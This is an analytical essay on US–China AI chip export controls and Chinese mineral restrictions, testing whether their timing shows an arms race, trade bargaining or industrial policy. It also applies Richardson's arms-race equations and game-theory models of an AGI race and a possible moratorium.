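Developers can get the same performance from fewer chips by improving their algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests on a single scale of capability and compares the results with the compute used to train each model. According to the summary by the research group Epoch AI, the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

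Other estimates vary widely. An earlier study of the years 2012 to 2023 found a factor of three a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a factor of 16 to 60 a year for 2023 to 2025. It counts only the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute, and it includes improvements made after the initial training. That is the better measure for a follower, which wants to know how little compute it needs to copy what a leader has already done.

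These rates show how long a shortage of chips would hold a country back. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a developer with one *k*th of a rival's compute reaches the rival's present level after

ln *k* ÷ ln *g* years

A developer with a tenth of the compute would need 2.1 years if *g* is 3, 1.3 years if it is 6, and about seven months if it is 60. This assumes the developer learns the new methods as soon as anyone else does.

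Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outside estimates of training compute have typically been too high. Kaplan nonetheless calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

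According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks. But the figure applies to "most" cases, not all, and another user, Vladimir Nesov, points out that the company's largest models may have used more.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations needs few physical resources. An Nvidia H100, a processor from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. At 40 percent of that speed, about 29,000 of them would finish the run in 100 days. Together with their cooling, they would draw around 40 megawatts, less than a hundredth of 1 percent of average American electricity consumption. Any large industrial country could supply that much power, and no embargo on gallium or copper would prevent the run.

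OpenAI's published record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training, is harder to interpret. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that this logarithmic measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Either better algorithms or larger training runs could explain the acceleration, and a curve of loss against time can't separate their effects.

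Progress in algorithms also depends on compute, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) builds this into its forecasts, so a slowdown in compute also slows progress in algorithms. Some improvements also work best in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a technique saves 10 percent at a small scale but makes a very large run four times as efficient. Davidson thinks the effect does little to slow companies that train at the frontier. A country with only small clusters would have more reason to worry, since it might never see the gain.

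AI takes resources to run as well as to train. The IEA finds that electricity use per AI task is falling at a rate unprecedented in the history of energy, yet total consumption keeps rising because people use AI more and give it harder jobs. A military with ten times the chips can run ten times as many copies of the same model, to search more satellite images or look for flaws in more networks.

Whether a shortage matters depends on the government's goal. If the United States wants to keep China from ever having a model that can break into American networks, denying China 90% of its compute might delay such a model by seven months to two years. If the United States wants to stay ahead, the advantage could last longer, because better algorithms also help the side with more chips.

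## Tracing US and Chinese restrictions on chips and minerals

Since October 2022 the United States has limited China's access to advanced AI chips, and since August 2023 China has limited exports of metals used in chips and weapons. Many people describe these restrictions as rounds of an arms race. If that is right, each government's restrictions should follow the other's, and listing them by date can show whether they do.

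### Why control of a hub gives a state power

In *The Dawn of a New Cold War* (2026), Feffer writes that "China has the rocks, and America has the chips." *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how states exploit such positions. Much of the world's trade, finance and communication passes through a few hubs, because it is cheapest to connect where everybody else has already connected. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it and cut others off.

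The best-known example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

In *RARE/EARTH*, Nelson (2025) applies the idea to the copper, gallium and rare earths that AI depends on. She traces it to the economist Albert Hirschman, who showed in the 1940s how one country's dependence on trade can give another political leverage.

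An export licence lets a government block a sale and learn about the buyer. A Chinese exporter of dysprosium has to tell the Ministry of Commerce who will use the metal and what for, so the ministry learns about foreign factories even when it approves the sale. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion* says Beijing uses its licences to map its rivals' defence industries. American rules have also required chip exporters and data centres to investigate who owns their customers since November 2026, as Johnson reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

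To restrict mineral exports, a state needs both refineries and laws that companies must obey. In September 2010 Japan's coast guard detained a Chinese trawler captain near disputed islands. Chinese customs then halted rare-earth shipments to Japan, and prices rose about tenfold over the following year. Beijing published no rule and denied that there was an embargo. China's Export Control Law took effect in December 2020. Detailed regulations on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, followed on December 1, 2024. Two days later China banned the sale of three metals to the United States.

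### A dated record of China's moves

To test for reciprocity, an analyst can note four things about each move: the good it affects, the government's stated reason, the time since the rival's last move, and any sign that the government had already planned it. A short gap suggests a response, while an earlier law or a long drafting process suggests that the government would have acted anyway. Sometimes both are true, because a ministry can prepare a measure for years and hold it until it is provoked. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* calls China's June 2026 restrictions on ten American companies a long-planned response, but they came exactly two weeks after the United States added companies to its list of Chinese military companies.

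| Date | What China restricted | Latest major American move | Gap in days | Sign of earlier planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 3, 2023 | Gallium, germanium (licence) | Chip controls, October 7, 2022 | 269 | Law in force since 2020 |
| October 20, 2023 | Graphite (licence) | Tighter chip controls, October 17 | 3 | Replaced older temporary controls |
| August 15, 2024 | Antimony (licence) | Tariffs on electric cars and chips, May 14 | 93 | No obvious trigger |
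| December 3, 2024 | Gallium, germanium, antimony (ban on sales to the US) | Controls on memory chips and chipmaking tools, December 2 | 1 | Regulations in force since December 1 |
| February 4, 2025 | Tungsten, indium and three other metals (licence) | Tariffs, same day | 0 | Trump had given notice of the tariffs |
| April 4, 2025 | Seven rare earths (licence) | Tariffs, April 2 | 2 | None known |
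| October 9, 2025 | Five more rare earths, foreign-made goods (licence) | Blacklist extended to subsidiaries, September 29 | 10 | Six detailed announcements at once |
| June 22, 2026 | Dual-use exports to ten US companies | More firms on the military companies list, June 8 | 14 | Long planned, according to Shanghai Metals Market |

The stated reason is the least useful detail to record about a restriction, because China's Ministry of Commerce nearly always cites national security. An exception came in June 2026, when the ministry said it was acting "in response to the US government's egregious act" (CNA, *China imposes export controls on 10 US companies*, 2026).

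Six of the eight Chinese moves came within two weeks of a major American one. Assuming a dozen major American moves between October 2022 and November 2026, the two weeks after each would cover about 11 percent of the days. If China had picked its dates without regard to American actions, the chance of six or more falling in those two-week periods would be about 1 in 23,000.

That result depends on which US actions count as major. The US government adds Chinese companies to its blacklists so often that a less selective count might include 40 actions. The two-week periods could then cover 37 percent of the days, and the chance of six or more matches would be about 3 percent. The dates are therefore good evidence that China was responding, but weaker evidence than they first appear.

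The record also needs to include other countries. China's licensing of gallium and germanium came almost nine months after the American chip controls, but only three days after the Dutch government published limits on exports of chipmaking machines. Washington had pressed the Dutch to adopt those limits.

China's rare-earth controls of April 2025 came two days after Trump's tariffs. This timing supports the usual view, shared by Seth (2026) in *Can the US and its allies break China’s grip on rare earths*, that China was responding to the tariffs. Ganglani (2026), in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*, misleadingly presents the controls as retaliation for American chip controls that began in 2022.

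The clearest case of one side responding to the other over AI came in December 2024. On December 2 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of more chipmaking tools and of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors. It also blacklisted 140 organisations. The department said it wanted to slow China's development of advanced chips for weapons and military AI. The next day China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and sales of all dual-use goods to American military users.

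But China also retaliates quickly with export restrictions against governments that are not its rivals in AI. On July 23, 2026, the European Union sanctioned 14 mainland Chinese and Hong Kong companies over Russia. China restricted dual-use exports to 14 European organisations the next day, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *China Puts EU Entities in Export Control Watchlist, Targeting Rare-Earth Supply Chains* (2026). In early 2026 it cut off some exports to Japan after the Japanese prime minister said that Japan's armed forces could intervene if China used force against Taiwan. China now retaliates quickly in many disputes, so a short gap between US and Chinese restrictions doesn't show that AI is the cause.

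### American rules and Chinese workarounds

American chip controls don't follow Chinese mineral controls in the same way. No comparable Chinese restriction came before the US rules of October 7, 2022, which covered advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The Commerce Department said China was using such chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. That goal did not depend on what China had just done to American trade.

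Most of the later rules closed gaps in the earlier ones:

- **Slower chips.** Nvidia designed the H800 for China with slower links between chips, so that it passed the 2022 limits. The Commerce Department restricted it in October 2023. DeepSeek had already acquired enough of them to train the model underlying its "Sputnik moment" release on 2,048 H800s.
- **Subsidiaries.** In September 2025 the department extended its blacklist to companies that blacklisted firms owned by half or more.
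- **Foreign branches.** On May 31, 2026, it confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the buyer is. Chinese firms may have bought chips through foreign branches for 18 months, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), although Trump administration officials disputed that there had been a gap.
- **Renting.** A Chinese company that can't buy an Nvidia processor could still rent time on one in another country, as TechSpot explains in *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts this.

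The rental rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of compute. Data centres that their owners have linked together count as one site. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. At 40 percent of their peak speed, these would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough compute to adapt and run existing models, but not enough at one site to train a frontier model from scratch.

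The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick judged that these countries pose a "higher-than-normal risk" of passing chips on.

The US rule on remote access to supercomputing shows signs of earlier planning and of a domestic trigger, neither of which involves a new Chinese restriction. The law firm Wiley Rein calls the rule "long-awaited" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes it as the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. Huang had reportedly had a relationship with an associate at Megaspeed, a company that made deals worth $12 billion for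 Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China.

Smuggling is hard to measure, but few people still deny that it happens. In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence of diversion and pointed out that one of Nvidia's systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On December 3, 2026, he told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," as quoted in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

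Export controls largely cannot prevent other workarounds. Chinese companies bought chips and memory in bulk before new rules took effect. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made without the best Dutch chipmaking machines. Huawei also makes AI processors, and the controls have given Chinese developers a strong reason to buy them, though Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022.

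A developer can also train its model on a rival model's outputs, which is called distillation. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. This takes much less compute than developing the same skills from scratch. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. Limits on chip sales can't stop distillation, because anyone with an account can collect the answers. Distillation is more useful for catching up than for taking the lead, because the weaker model mostly learns what the stronger one can already do.

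The United States is reciprocating in a sense, but it is mostly responding to Chinese efforts to get around US restrictions rather than to China's own restrictions. A cycle like this can continue even if China never restricts another mineral.

### The October 2025 controls and the truce

China's announcements of October 9, 2025 are the only part of the Chinese record that mentions AI. The Ministry of Commerce added five rare earths to the seven it had restricted in April and claimed authority over goods made in other countries. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. The United States had used the same kind of rule against Huawei.

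The ministry set different terms for different users. It would normally refuse licences for foreign armed forces. It would decide case by case on three uses:

- making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips with at least 256 layers
- making the equipment and materials for those chips
- research on AI with potential military uses

China's chip terms resemble the American rules of 2022, which covered logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below and memory chips with at least 128 layers. Since chipmaking equipment contains rare-earth magnets, China could in principle have used the terms to slow production of the most advanced chips in Taiwan. One of the five added elements was erbium, which data centres need for optical fibre.

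Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff the day after the announcement, and three weeks later he met Xi in Busan, South Korea. According to Ganglani, Trump agreed to lower tariffs, and Xi agreed to pause the new controls, buy soybeans again and act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl. Washington also suspended its rule on subsidiaries for a year. China suspended its controls on November 7. The terms for foreign-made goods were not due to take effect until December 1, so no foreign company had to apply under them for a licence to do military AI research.

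The April controls, which China never paused, had a much larger effect and stopped factories. Japan's trade promotion agency judged from the number of enquiries it received that they affected companies most, according to Asiatopro's *中国のレアアース輸出規制はいま何が有効か* (2026), a Japanese guide to the rules. The more dramatic announcement therefore served mainly as leverage in negotiations.

### What China promised in May 2026

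Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026, the first American president to do so since 2017. The two governments agreed to set up boards for trade and investment. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion* quotes a White House announcement that China "will address U.S. concerns regarding supply chain shortages" of rare earths and other critical minerals, including yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium.

This commitment is weak because the quoted sentence contains no tonnage, deadline or number of licences, and China could "address" a concern without approving a single shipment. Of the four minerals, yttrium and scandium have needed licences since April 2025 and some forms of indium since February 2025, but neodymium was on neither rare-earth list. The White House did not name dysprosium or terbium, which missile magnets need, though the word "including" means the commitment could cover them. The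 terms do show that the United States now has to negotiate for materials it used to buy freely.

Both governments kept adding restrictions despite the friendlier mood. The American guidance on foreign branches came about two weeks after the visit. China responded only by urging the United States to "correct its erroneous practices", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). But it responded to the American listing of June 8 with its own list of ten companies, including MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, two of the firms trying to end American dependence on Chinese magnets. Shanghai Metals Market considers the move largely symbolic for China's magnet exports but thinks it could delay the American projects and make them more expensive. China was trying to block an American workaround, just as the United States did to China with the rental rule.

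### Where the controls stand in December 2026

The Busan truce now runs until January 10, 2027. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the extension in September, and China extended its side on November 9, the day before the pause was due to end, as AsiaOne reports in *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

| Control | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
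| US limits on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | In force since 2022; licences possible for some chips |
| US limits on renting compute to Chinese companies | In force since November 19 |
| US controls on exports of AI model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | No longer on the books since November 19 |
| China's licences for gallium and germanium | In force since August 2023 |
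| China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | On hold until January 27, 2027 |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to US military users | In force since December 2024 |
| China's licences for seven rare earths | In force since April 2025 |
| China's controls of October 2025 | On hold until January 10, 2027 |

Data centres that already rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have until February 17, 90 days after November 19, to obtain a licence.

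The events of November 2026 are a good test of whether restrictions lead to more restrictions. On November 16 the US Commerce Department announced its rule on renting remote access to advanced chips. The next day China's Ministry of Commerce threatened countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way", as Global Times reports in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). On November 19 Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where they and Vladimir Putin reached no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

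Then, on November 24, the ministry extended its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban by two months, but kept the ban on sales to military users. A Chinese researcher quoted in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) called this "continued goodwill and flexibility". China responded to a new chip restriction by extending a concession. It may just be waiting, since both suspensions expire in January and it can restore the controls at any time.

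### How the United States adapts

American buyers got around the gallium ban partly by importing through other countries. Replacing Chinese refineries and magnet factories takes longer. In July 2025, three months after China's rare-earth controls, the Pentagon agreed to take a stake of roughly 15 percent in MP Materials, which mines rare earths in California and makes magnets in Texas. The Pentagon also guaranteed the company a price of $110 a kilogram for ten years for neodymium-praseodymium, the main ingredient of its magnets. Neodymium oxide, a closely related material, recently cost $73 a kilogram. If neodymium-praseodymium sold for the same price, the government would owe the company about $37 a kilogram.

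The guarantee makes the American project less sensitive to diplomacy, because MP Materials can keep building even if Beijing lifts every control and cheap Chinese exports return.

The timing suggests that China's restrictions accelerated an existing US policy. In December 2023, more than a year before the rare-earth controls, Congress passed a law on the Pentagon's magnet purchases. Starting January 1, 2027, it bars the Pentagon from buying certain magnets if any stage of their production took place in China. In February 2026 Trump announced Project Vault, a stockpile of critical minerals with about $12 billion in funding, most of it a government loan, and in July he signed an order on military supply chains. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion* estimates that most new projects in the United States and allied countries will not reach full scale before about 2035, so China's leverage will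 last for years even if every American plan succeeds.

Each time a state uses a chokepoint, its customers adapt and the chokepoint loses value. A government therefore has reason to threaten restrictions more often than it imposes them, and to lift them before too many customers find another supplier. China's short suspensions of its export restrictions are consistent with this. They let metal exports continue, which discourages private investment in rival refineries, while China can still threaten to restrict them again.

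### An arms race, a trade negotiation or two industrial policies?

The restrictions could be part of an arms race, moves in a trade negotiation, or by-products of industrial policies that would exist anyway. If they are part of an arms race, governments are likely to refuse to trade away anything that would strengthen the rival's armed forces. If they are negotiating moves, they are likely to appear around tariffs and summits and disappear when the other side makes concessions. If they are by-products of industrial policy, they are likely to follow domestic plans and continue when relations improve.

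The American chip controls of 2022 and 2024 fit an arms race fairly well, because their stated purpose was to hold back China's military AI. China's ban on dual-use exports to American military users also fits, and it has stayed in force through every truce. The October 2025 term on military AI would fit too, but China gave it up within a month in a deal that also covered soybeans.

American behaviour since then fits an arms race much less well. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a more powerful chip than any it could then legally sell there, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. From that month to May 2026 the Commerce Department approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). That figure counts approvals rather than shipments, so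 it doesn't measure compute China has received. But even if the chips averaged only a fifth of an H100's speed, they would be enough for six simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations, each lasting 100 days. A government that believed these chips would decide an arms race would probably not allow their sale in return for a share of the revenue.

Ordinary trade bargaining explains the timing of most moves since 2025. China introduced rare-earth controls two days after a tariff announcement and again three weeks before a summit. The United States blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, a reversal that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said was part of the deal over rare-earth magnets. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion* credits China's restrictions with winning lower tariffs, a halt to new American technology controls and the removal of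 some old ones.

Bargaining doesn't explain why the permanent part of each country's system keeps growing. China invested an estimated $57 billion in critical minerals from 2000 to 2021, while the United States and Europe together committed about $2 billion. China's investment came before the 2022 chip rule, so it wasn't a response to it. China Daily's *Rules-based critical mineral export oversight enhanced* (2026) presents the export controls as part of a broader effort to manage strategic resources. In September 2025, China's internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, which helped Chinese chipmakers but left AI developers with less compute. In October 2026, the Trump administration ordered civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, as People's Daily Online reports in *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*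 (2026). Such policies protect home industries and would probably survive a trade deal.

The best overall account is that military rivalry led to the chip controls, industrial policy created the tools for restricting exports, and trade disputes now determine when each side uses them. The American rules of 2022 and 2024, taken alone, look like part of an arms race, while events since April 2025 look more like a trade war in which AI chips are one of the things being bargained over.

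The restrictions have so far given the two governments leverage, but there is no public evidence that either bought a weapon because the other had restricted a chip or a metal. The closest thing to a military build-up is the American investment in magnets, but cars and factory robots also use magnets, and the investment mainly protects the production of weapons that the Pentagon already planned to buy. Some restrictions may temporarily reduce the number of weapons. In August 2026 China tightened controls on exports of drones and drone parts to the United States in response to American measures against Chinese companies, according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026). At the time, the Pentagon was asking Congress to quadruple its spending on autonomous systems, and a shortage of Chinese motors and batteries would make its drones harder to build.

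## Modelling how rivalry escalates

The dates of the chip and mineral restrictions suggest who was responding to whom, but not whether the responses will escalate or die away. Mathematical models can show what that depends on. Lewis Fry Richardson's equations describe how arms levels change if governments simply react to each other. Game theory assumes that governments think ahead and choose what suits them best, given what the rival may do.

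### Richardson's equations

Richardson was a British physicist and Quaker, best known for his work on the mathematics of weather. He began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War, as Smith (2020) recounts in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*. For two countries, the equations are:

dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

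- *x* and *y* are the two countries' levels of arms, usually measured by military spending, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change.
- *k* and *l* are the reactions, or how strongly each country adds arms in response to the other's.
- *α* and *β* are the costs, or how strongly the expense and fatigue of a country's existing arms hold back further growth.
- *g* and *h* are the grievances, or how fast each country would arm if neither had any weapons yet. They are negative for a contented country.

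Arms stop changing when both right-hand sides equal zero. That happens at

x₀ = (βg + kh) ÷ (αβ − kl) and y₀ = (lg + αh) ÷ (αβ − kl)

To see whether the countries return to these levels after a shock, let X and Y be their distances from them. The grievances drop out, which leaves dX/dt = kY − αX and dY/dt = lX − βY. Now suppose that both distances grow or shrink at the same constant rate λ. Substituting this into the two equations gives

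λ² + (α + β)λ + (αβ − kl) = 0

This equation has two real solutions, which add up to −(α + β) and multiply to αβ − kl. If αβ is greater than kl, both solutions are negative, so the effect of any shock fades and the system is stable. If αβ is smaller than kl, one solution is positive and the effect grows exponentially. Because kl is the product of the two countries' reactions, a country that reacts strongly can't cause a runaway race if its rival hardly reacts.

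### What an embargo does in the model

If the two countries are identical, the formula for the stable level shrinks to g ÷ (α − k).

| Case | Reaction | Cost | Grievance | Stable level of arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the embargo | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 | 10 |
| Embargo doubles grievance | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2 | 20 |
| Embargo also raises cost | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | 10 |
| Reaction exceeds cost | 0.35 | 0.3 | 1 | None |

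In the last case, arms eventually grow by about 5 percent a year and double every 14 years, for as long as both countries can pay.

Real embargoes are often one-sided. If only the target's grievance doubles, the target settles at 16 and the country that imposed the embargo, which has to respond to a better-armed rival, settles at 14. If the embargo also works as intended and raises the target's cost to 0.4, both countries return to 10, their level before the embargo, but with less trade.

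Resource denial therefore reduces the target's arming only if it raises the target's costs by enough to outweigh the anger it provokes. This is hard to do with most minerals, because they make up so little of the price of a weapon or a data centre. The exception is a complete cut-off of a mineral with no substitute, which stops production for a while. Restricting chips is more likely to work, because compute is a large part of the cost of AI, although better algorithms weaken the effect over time.

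Richardson gave another reason for caution. According to the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, he counted trade as negative arms, so *x* is a country's defence budget minus its exports to the rival. In this model, cancelling $10 billion of exports has the same effect on the rival as spending another $10 billion on weapons. Nobody should take the dollar-for-dollar rate literally, but a count of weapons alone would miss the effect of lost trade.

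### How well the equations fit

Richardson tested his equations on the years before the First World War, with France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. He assumed that the two alliances reacted equally strongly to each other and had equal costs, which let him add the two equations and work with the total.

| Year | Combined defence budgets (£ million) | Excess over £195 million |
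|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 199.2 | 4.2 |
| 1910 | 204.8 | 9.8 |
| 1911 | 214.9 | 19.9 |
| 1912 | 238.7 | 43.7 |
| 1913 | 289.0 | 94.0 |

In Richardson's equations, the alliances' combined military spending rises each year in proportion to its excess over a fixed level. With that level at about £195 million, the excess more than doubled every year, and the effect of each side's reaction to the other exceeded the restraining effect of cost by about 0.73 a year. Richardson read the £195 million as the amount of military spending that goodwill between the alliances could offset. Annual growth in combined spending rose from 3 percent in 1910 to 21 percent in 1913, well within the range that Wallace later gave for arms races.

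The close fit is limited evidence that the countries were reacting to each other, because Richardson drew a line with two adjustable numbers through four points. As Smith points out, spending can also grow exponentially because each country has a powerful arms industry, or because both are responding to a third country. Exponential growth alone therefore doesn't show that two countries are reacting to each other. Richardson himself noted that other wars had no arms race before them.

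Later researchers have tested for the reaction directly by checking whether one country's spending helps to predict its rival's. They have found little evidence of equations that stay stable over time. India and Pakistan looked like the best case from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship between their spending seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. So even for two hostile neighbours with decades of published budgets, the estimated reaction did not predict later spending.

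The outcome also depends on whether a government reacts to the size of its rival's arsenal or to the gap between the two. If it reacts to the gap, the arsenals in the model always level off, however strong the reaction. With a cost of 0.3 and a grievance of 1, each side stops at about 3.3. Wanting to be ahead has the same effect as an extra grievance. If both governments want a lead of 5 and react to the shortfall at a rate of 0.2, both stop at about 6.7 and neither gets its lead. Richardson dismissed this version as inadequate because arms races do happen, though he had no doubt that rivalry of this kind played some part.

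Two contented countries can still enter an arms race. If reaction is 0.35, cost is 0.3 and grievance is −1, the model has an unstable balance point at 20. Both countries disarm if they start below it and arm without limit if they start above it. This is an example of the security dilemma, and it led Richardson to suspect that "much of what is blamed as aggressive intentions" was only defensiveness.

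Rivalry can also move in cycles when states respond slowly. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds a reaction time to a more elaborate version of the equations and finds that, beyond certain critical delays, a steady level can turn into recurring cycles of build-up and détente. Delays can be long in competition for resources. For example, a refinery that a government funds today in response to last year's embargo might not open until the 2030s. A few years of rapid growth could therefore be the upswing of a cycle, in which case an analyst who extrapolated from them would wrongly predict a runaway race.

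### The race as a game

Richardson called his equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Game theory is about people who do. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that are pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hold back or to accelerate by neglecting safety. The payoffs depend on four quantities:

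- The country that reaches AGI first gets *A*.
- The other country gets *B*.
- If only one accelerates, the cautious country still comes first with probability *q*, which is less than one half. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance.
- If either country accelerates, both suffer an expected loss of *c* from accidents, misuse or war.

For example, if *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *q* = 0.25, each country can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 when both hold back. A country that accelerates alone can expect 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 − *c*, or 8 − *c*, while its cautious rival can expect 4 − *c*. If both accelerate, each can expect 6 − *c*.

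Suppose first that both governments consider the danger small, with *c* = 1. Each cell gives the first country's payoff, then the second's.

| Low danger | Second holds back | Second accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **First holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **First accelerates** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by accelerating, whether its rival holds back (7 instead of 6) or accelerates (5 instead of 3). Both therefore accelerate and get 5, although both would have got 6 if they had held back.

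Now suppose that both consider the danger greater, with *c* = 4.

| High danger | Second holds back | Second accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **First holds back** | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| **First accelerates** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

In a stag hunt model of an arms race, each government does better by matching its rival, holding back if the rival holds back and accelerating if it accelerates. The game is named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them could leave to catch a hare alone. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, and each government's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

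The game changes from one to the other where *c* equals (0.5 − *q*)(*A* − *B*), which is 2 in this example. Which game the states are in therefore depends on the value of coming second, *B*, as well as on the danger, *c*. If Arbel and Tokson are right that a lead in AI is worth little, *B* is closer to *A*. Setting *B* to 8 lowers the threshold to 0.5, so even the low danger of 1 produces a stag hunt.

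Fear of AGI never removes the race in this model, because one reckless country is enough to cause the whole loss. But it does reduce how confident a government must be that its rival will hold back before it should do the same. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will do so is greater than 2 ÷ *c*, which is one half when *c* is 4 and one tenth when *c* is 20.

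Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same danger. If Washington put *c* at 4 and Beijing put it at 1, Beijing would accelerate regardless, and Washington, knowing this, would too. Convincing one government of the danger achieves nothing unless the other is also convinced and each knows that the other is.

Cooperation is easier if the countries choose repeatedly until one of them reaches AGI, because each can threaten to accelerate permanently if it catches the other accelerating. If ordinary profits are the same at either pace, the threat works as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is less than *c* divided by 2, the dividing line. With *c* = 1, which gave a prisoner's dilemma in the single-choice game, restraint can last if that chance is below one half. A round is in effect the time it takes to notice that the rival has sped up, so faster detection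 helps. The threat weakens as AGI seems nearer.

Several critics of racing think the stag hunt is the right model. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the pursuit of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, a trust dilemma. They argue that if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, racing for it also raises the risk of a great-power war and of losing control of the system, so the usual reasons for racing are also reasons to avoid a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that racing makes rivals more likely to race, an effect missing from models in which both sides choose once, at the same time. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that conditions for cooperation can appear once the game includes dangers that build up over time.

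### Would a greater danger stop the race?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a state's own interest. In its model, a state either pauses, which removes the risk of catastrophe, or races, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0 in a winner-takes-all contest, and both states lose *C* in a catastrophe. The states differ in capability, and luck partly determines who wins.

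For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest where luck matters little, the formulas give three ranges:

- If *C* is below about 1.6, both race.
- If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, a mutual race and a mutual pause are both stable, as in a stag hunt.
- If *C* is above 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

Human extinction is surely more than nine times as bad as winning is good, so on these numbers both governments should already have paused. Neither has, which suggests they think the risk is far below 15 percent or doubt that anyone can build superintelligence soon.

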